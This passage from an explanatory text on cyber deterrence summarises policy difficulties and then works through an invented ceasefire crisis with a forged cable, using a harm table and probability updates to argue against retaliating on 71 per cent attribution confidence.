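Gekker and colleagues list other difficulties. A precise promise limits the government's options, but a vague one may not be believed. Naming certain systems as strategic assets reveals to adversaries which ones are valuable and perhaps vulnerable. The government can usually identify a culprit but often can't prove it in public, so the policy has to specify how the government would respond when the accused denies everything. In early 2026, when they wrote, no office was responsible for drafting the policy. Joseph Nye's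 *Deterrence and Dissuasion in Cyberspace* (2017) lists three means of deterrence besides punishment: defences that make attacks fail, economic ties that mean an attack would also hurt the attacker, and norms. The Stimson Center's *Beyond Denial* reports that most specialists have come to think traditional deterrence is poorly suited to cyber operations, but it still argues for a credible strategy.

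### Acting on 71 per cent in a crisis

Suppose both armies have put their artillery on alert, and the minister has to address parliament at 18:00. The investigators are certain somebody altered the cable, because the ministry has both versions. They are 71 per cent sure that the north altered it.

The table compares three responses on an invented scale of harm, where 0 is none and 100 is a return to war. The retaliation is a cyber operation against the northern intelligence service's servers. Its numbers are based on an assumption that favours retaliation, namely that if the north is guilty, it will give in and not strike back.

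| Response | Harm if the north did it | Harm if someone else did | Average at 71% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct the record and ask the north | 15 | 5 | 12.1 |
| Accuse the north in public | 10 | 40 | 18.7 |
| Retaliate | 5 | 95 | 31.1 |

Asking a guilty north lets it hide evidence and try again. Retaliating against an innocent north could end the ceasefire, which may be what the real culprit wanted. On these figures, retaliation does less harm than asking only if the ministry is more than 90 per cent sure that the north is guilty. If a guilty north would hit back, raising the 5 to 30, retaliation would do more harm whether or not the north was responsible.

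The investigators' estimates ranged from 48 to 92 per cent, depending on their assumptions. Retaliation is 2 points better than asking at 92 per cent, but 42 points worse at 48 per cent. A minister who can't tell which analyst is right should not retaliate.

The ministry would first shut out the intruder, then do the following before 18:00:

1. **Correct the record.** The minister withdraws the claim that the south attacked the bridge and says that somebody altered a report. This needs no view on who did it. But the original cable blamed the north for the attack, so listeners will assume that the north also forged the cable. The minister should say explicitly that these are separate questions and that the second is still open.
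2. **Ask the country that hosts the server to preserve it.** The machine may contain the best remaining evidence, and its owner could wipe it within hours.
3. **Ask the north directly,** over a line both sides have already tested. The message gives the server's address and the time of the edit, asks for any records, and sets a deadline. It leaves out how the ministry connected the server with the northern service.
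4. **Brief two or three allies** and ask what they know.

The ministry would learn almost nothing from a denial, but it might learn something from records. Suppose an innocent north would supply convincing records 40 per cent of the time, and a guilty north could forge them 10 per cent of the time. If the ministry receives such records, the probability that the north is guilty falls from 71 to 38 per cent. If it doesn't, the probability rises only to 79 per cent, still well short of 90. The north's refusal to supply records would therefore not justify retaliation. The ally's recording could justify a public accusation, which the minister could make after the guns had stood down.
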